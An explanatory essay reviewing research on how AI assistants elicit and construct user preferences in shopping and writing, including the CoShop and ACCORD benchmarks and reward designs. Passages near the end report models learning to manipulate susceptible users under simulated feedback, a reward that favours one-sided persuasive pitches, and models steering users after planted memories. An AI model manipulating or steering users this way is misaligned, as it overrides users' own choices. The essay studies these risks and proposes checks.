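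GPT-4 asked some people open questions, for example about their hobbies. It asked others yes-or-no questions or had them judge examples it had made up. Comparison groups wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or, in the news task, labelled real articles. In the news and email tasks, GPT-4 predicted people's answers better after asking open questions than after reading their paragraphs. In the bread task, it did about as well either way. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and said the questions raised points they hadn't thought of.

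If the questions raised new points, some people may have formed their views during the interview. Li and colleagues report that the interviews did not shift preferences. They compared how often interviewed people and people who had written a paragraph answered "yes" to each test question, and the rates were usually close. But this comparison could miss shifts in opposite directions, for example if a question about a starving thief made some people more lenient and others stricter. Writing a paragraph can also help someone form a view, so neither group's answers show what people would have said beforehand.

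### When the user has no answer yet

An assistant's question helps only if the user can answer it. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks a chatbot for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, so she asks for "a unique tone". The chatbot asks what kind of unique tone she wants, but she doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after is too distant. She realises only after several more attempts that she wants a personal but restrained essay.

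The first-time boot buyer is in the same position when an assistant asks how deep a tread she wants. Suggesting answers makes the question easier, but she may then simply adopt one.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw people borrow suggestions in this way. They asked 400 people to describe the feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about it, while the others revised their descriptions using written guidance. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview and 29% preferred the one based on their original description. The others were split almost evenly between their old and new feeds. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them.

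People may copy suggestions just to save typing, since it is easier to recognise what they want in a list than to describe it. But people with no view may also copy whatever sounds reasonable. We can't tell which happened from whether they like the resulting feed, because a man who has just told an interviewer that he wants strictly factual sports posts may judge the feed by that standard, even if he didn't have it ten minutes earlier. Researchers could find out by giving people different suggestions at random and checking whether they end up wanting different feeds.

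### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues built a model of users, called CoPref, in which different preferences need different kinds of help. At each turn t, the user has a preference state Sₜ, the set of features on which she has formed a preference so far. It starts small and grows according to this rule:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + any features that the assistant's message covers in a way that can unlock them

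The model divides features into three types, with names borrowed from economics.

| Type of feature | Example | A question unlocks it | Showing items unlocks it | An explanation unlocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Price or size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experience | A detachable hood | No | Yes | No |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | No | No | Yes |

To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could state a preference, ask for examples, ask for an explanation or say they didn't care. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once, and 44% asked for both. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after reading an explanation.

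These figures show that most people could answer after getting help, but not how much the help mattered. The study had no comparison group that heard the question again without help, and some people might have answered anyway. The researchers also counted any written preference as a success. If someone sees several round-necked sweaters and then types "round neck", the examples may have reminded her of a long-standing taste or given her a new one. The study was small, and most participants were probably under 30.

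Every feature except gender fell into different categories for different people, so an assistant can't work from a fixed list of features that need explaining.

### The CoShop benchmark

CoShop tests shopping assistants on simulated users who follow this model. It covers clothes, films and books, with 100 users in each domain. Each user has a hidden target, which is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. A test has four stages:

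1. Conversation: the assistant talks with the user for up to five turns. It can ask up to 20 questions and show up to 10 items.
2. Research: it searches the catalogue more thoroughly, retrieving up to 250 items.
3. Report: it recommends and describes five items.
4. Selection: the user picks one, judging only by the features in her final preference state.

The main measure is team accuracy, the share of users who end up with their target. This requires the assistant to include the target in its report and the user to know enough about what she wants to recognise it. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target in 65% of its reports, but only 56% of users picked it. No model had higher team accuracy in any domain.

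The table shows team accuracy averaged over the three domains for two of the five models. In the middle column, users start with the same incomplete preferences, but a question can unlock any feature.

| Model | Knows all preferences from the start | Questions can unlock everything | Some features need examples or explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3% | 51.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 57.0% | 27.7% |

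Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell 43 points when it had to learn the user's preferences in a short conversation, even though the user could answer any question. It fell another 24 points when the user sometimes needed other kinds of help. GPT-5.2 lost most of its accuracy at this second step.

The models asked many questions and showed some items, but they rarely explained a feature unless the user asked. This may be partly due to the test. The instructions told assistants to keep their messages brief, but an explanation counted only if it was at least a paragraph long and covered the user's hidden preference. However, the instructions also summarised the theory behind the three types of feature, so the models had been told that questions would not always be enough.

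The way Saracay and colleagues sorted features is also debatable. They inferred each feature's type from the customer's past purchases. A feature was a search feature if the customer had chosen the target's value more than twice as often as its share of the catalogue would predict, and a credence feature if she had chosen it no more than half as often as predicted. This rule makes the author's name a credence feature for every reader, so a simulated reader has to read a paragraph about authors before she can say which one she wants. Most real readers could just name a favourite. This mismatch may help explain why accuracy was lowest for books.

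Replacing an assistant's descriptions of items with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's team accuracy from 36% to 46%. Access to the user's purchase history made little difference.

There seem to be no published CoShop results for newer models, so current assistants may score higher. A related benchmark, *ACCORD* (2026), tested slightly older models on shopping and travel. It includes "triggered" preferences, which a simulated user forms only after the assistant mentions a relevant feature. In shopping, the models scored 0.09 to 0.30 out of 1 on these preferences, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on firm preferences that the user had not mentioned. In travel, the triggered preferences were not consistently the hardest. Prompting the models to think about what they didn't know did not consistently improve their results.

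### One conversation, turn by turn

Saracay and colleagues publish a conversation in which GPT-5.2 helps a simulated shopper find a dress. The conversation lasted ten turns, twice the limit in the main tests. The shopper's hidden target was a black cotton dress with a frilled collar and a gathered waist.

| What the assistant did | What this added to her preference state | Features in total |
|---|---|---|
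| Nothing yet | Dress, A-line shape, no hood, no pockets | 4 |
| Asked eight questions | Casual, plain, black | 7 |
| Explained fabrics, at her request | Cotton | 8 |
| Asked more questions for five turns | Nothing | 8 |
| Showed six black dresses | Collar, gathered waist, no stretch, no lining, not sportswear, $40 at most | 14 |
| Showed three more dresses | Women's, buttons, frilled trim | 17 |

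The assistant asked the shopper about her budget in the first turn, and she said she wasn't sure. She gave a limit of $40 only after seeing dresses with prices. Five more turns of questions added nothing, partly because the assistant kept confirming that she didn't want pockets. She then added six features after seeing the six dresses, compared with four from all the earlier questions and explanations.

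One entry in the table is wrong because the program that matches questions to features missed a question about necklines. The assistant asked it at the start, and the shopper could have answered it. In a sample of 50 questions, the program agreed with human judges 74% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 talked to the same shopper without ever showing her a dress. Its closing summary listed "no strong preference" for her budget and for how the dress fastened. The target had a definite value for both, so the assistant had treated preferences she hadn't yet formed as indifference.

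### Training a model to uncover preferences

Kim and colleagues went further and trained models to help people work out what they want. The simulated users want a piece of writing or a drawing, and their preferences form trees that run from vague to specific. One branch might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". A language model builds the trees by listing the features of an existing work, such as a story posted on Reddit, and then making them gradually vaguer.

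The user starts with a few of the vague preferences, or intents, and can only ask for what she has already discovered. If Iₜ is the set of intents she has discovered by turn t, the basic rule is:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ + any next intents on the tree that the assistant's reply asks about directly or satisfies

An intent is "next" only if the user has already discovered the one above it. A user who knows she wants a pet can discover that she wants a cat if the assistant writes about a cat or asks whether she would like one, but not if it only asks "What kind of pet?"

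Near misses also count towards discovering an intent. A poem about a dog adds 0.25 towards a threshold that the program draws at random between 0 and 1 for each intent. If the threshold for "cat" is 0.6, two near misses aren't enough, but a third brings the total to 0.75 and makes the intent "emerging". She can then hint at it, and more near misses can make it fully discovered.

The reward for each reply is:

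reward = number of newly discovered intents − length penalty

During most of training, the penalty was 0.001 for each token (a word or part of a word) beyond 250, up to a maximum of 1. A 650-token reply that uncovers two intents therefore scores 2 − 0.4, or 1.6.

Kim and colleagues used this reward to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In creative writing, the trained Qwen scored 45.2 out of 100 for discovering intents, while the original model scored 39.0 when prompted to help users explore. The trained version also used about a third fewer tokens. Llama improved from 38.2 to 42.4 in creative writing but did not improve in technical writing. Prompting the original Llama to help users explore lowered its score in all three domains, because it mainly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer.

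The researchers then had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated their satisfaction with the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the original with the prompt. If each group had 25 people, which would fit these percentages, 21 people gave the trained model such a rating and 20 gave the original one. A difference of one person is weak evidence that the training helped, though people using the trained model also rated their finished writing higher and were satisfied earlier in the conversation.

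Some participants said that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs". It may have, but someone who had just adopted the model's idea might say the same. The experiments with swapped photographs suggest that users' impressions are a poor way to tell whether an assistant uncovered a preference or supplied it.

### What a hidden target leaves out

Both simulators set what the user will want before the conversation starts, so they test whether an assistant helps the user discover a preference, not construct one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their assistant can't direct simulated users towards anything they weren't already disposed to want.

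In the conversation about the dress, none of the six dresses the assistant showed had a collar or a gathered waist. After looking at them, the simulated shopper concluded that she wanted both. A real shopper with no firm views might have decided that she liked one of the six and left with different preferences.

In a sample task from *ACCORD*, a simulated shopper looking for protein powder realises she wants a tub with 19 servings as soon as the assistant mentions one. Few real shoppers would care about the difference between 19 servings and 20, so an assistant that never mentioned it would probably do them no harm.

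Even a real purchase is an imperfect target, because the customer might have bought a different dress if the shop had listed its dresses in another order. Saracay and colleagues also scored how closely the user's final choice resembled the target. For clothes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 87 out of 100, compared with 68 for items picked at random, although only 37% of its users found the exact target. In many of the apparent failures, the user may have chosen a dress that the customer would have liked just as much.

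Both simulators assume that the user won't change her mind. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption in their study with people and found a real reversal in only 4 of the 75 conversations. In one, a person asked for free verse and then wanted it to rhyme. The assumption is therefore reasonable within a single sitting, but it's less safe over longer periods, since people often changed their answers when they compared the same chatbot replies again three days later.

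### Can the reward tell help from steering?

Suppose Kim and colleagues' reward is applied to two assistants that talk to first-time boot buyers. The first sends a 250-token pitch for deep treads. The second sends a 650-token comparison of the grip, weight and wear of deep and shallow treads.

Half of the simulated buyers have a hidden preference for deep treads and half for shallow ones. Ignoring near misses, the pitch works half the time and earns 0.5 on average. The comparison covers both possibilities, so it always uncovers a preference and earns a higher reward of 1 − 0.4, or 0.6.

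Now suppose the buyers are real people with no preference, and that either message leads them to form one. The pitch gets a reward of 1 and the comparison still gets 0.6. The same formula now favours the pitch because it counts new preferences regardless of how they were formed, and its length penalty is smaller for a one-sided message than for a balanced one.

This is partly a defence of training with hidden targets. In the simulator, the model gets no reward for pushing a user towards something outside her tree, so training encourages it to offer different possibilities. That habit could also help real users. But none of the simulated users can be led astray, so training gives the model no incentive to learn restraint. The problem would be worse if a company trained on live conversations and rewarded the model whenever a customer stated a new preference. Williams and Carroll found that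 models trained on simulated feedback could learn to manipulate susceptible users even when those users were a small minority.

To separate help from steering, a reward needs information about what similar people would have wanted after a different conversation. A company could randomly vary how the assistant presents the options, and lower its score if this changes the result:

score = share of users who form a preference − c × difference between presentations

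Here c sets how heavily to penalise dependence on the presentation. The example below uses invented figures and sets c to 1.

| Assistant | Users who form a preference | Of these, want deep treads when they come first | Of these, want deep treads when they come second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 30% | 0.40 |
| B | 70% | 58% | 52% | 0.64 |

A would score highest if the reward only counted new preferences. B has the highest adjusted score. It leaves more people undecided but has much less influence on what the others want.

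An assistant could still pass this test by praising deep treads in every conversation, because buyers would then want them whatever the order and the difference would be close to zero. To detect this bias, the company would also need to vary the arguments, or compare the assistant with one from a developer that has nothing to gain from selling deep treads. Kanwal and Tran's limits on how far an assistant may move someone's preferences need a similar comparison.

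The score also describes an assistant's effect on a group, so it can't show whether the assistant steered one particular buyer. If she had no preference to begin with, something about the conversation was always going to influence her. Choosing the order at random doesn't remove that influence, but it stops a seller from using the order to push everyone the same way.

### Helping without steering

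The simplest safeguard is to show varied options. An assistant could show the boot buyer one boot with a deep tread and one with a shallow tread, describe both in equal detail, and include features she hasn't mentioned. Variety has limits, because some participants in Kim and colleagues' study found the suggestions overwhelming, while others found them too standardised. The researchers also found that models often offer options too similar to help. If millions of people choose from the same few suggestions, their preferences may become more alike even if the assistant never argues for any of them.

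The choice of options can steer people. A third boot that is clearly worse than one of the others could work as a decoy. Picking the options by an independent rule, such as taking the most and least expensive boots that fit, would give the seller less control, though it wouldn't be neutral.

An assistant should also give its reasons, including any stored preference it has relied on, because the user can't otherwise see that the preference is behind the answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 scenarios in which a user faced a choice, and counted how often they told the user what to do without explaining the trade-off. With neutral information in memory, they did so at most 3% of the time. After the researchers planted a preference in memory, the rate rose to 95% for a DeepSeek model, 80% for a Gemini model and 38% for a GLM model, while two other models stayed at 5% or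 below.

Saving a preference for later use is particularly risky when the person constructed it while choosing. If a boot buyer picks a deep tread because it came first in a list, and the assistant saves "likes deep treads", it may choose her next three pairs accordingly without mentioning the alternatives. It would be better to tell her that it picked deep treads because she chose them last time, and that they are heavier.

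Disclosure alone probably won't be enough. Warnings and labels had little effect on how often people chose the books that Salvi and colleagues' chatbots promoted, and warnings about biased writing suggestions didn't stop users' attitudes from shifting. An assistant's reasons for a recommendation are more useful if they include the case against it, since that gives the user grounds to disagree.

The assistant can also ask again in a different way. If the buyer chose a deep tread from a list, the assistant might later show her two boots with the order reversed and the extra weight stated. If she chooses differently, it should tell her and treat the question as unsettled. The repeated questions about pockets, by contrast, only confirmed what the shopper had already said. But people try to be consistent with answers they remember, as the anchoring experiments suggest, so a second answer a minute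 later may make a preference look firmer than it is. Asking a few days later, or after she has worn the boots, would be a better test.

Two changes to the assistant's records would make these measures easier. The assistant could store "hasn't decided" separately from "doesn't mind", which Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to do in its summary for the dress shopper. It could also record how each preference arose. The published CoShop conversations already label each feature as something the user knew at the start or learned from a question, an example or an explanation. A real assistant can't be sure what caused a preference, but it can record that a customer first asked for deep treads just after seeing three boots with deep treads. It could then check that preference before spending her money on it.

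These checks take time, and few people want to be questioned twice about a small purchase like tinned tomatoes. An assistant could reserve the extra checks for choices that are expensive or hard to undo, and for preferences it is about to reuse many times. Asking the employee about her pension again a week later takes a few minutes, while a preference she formed by accident could affect her income for decades.
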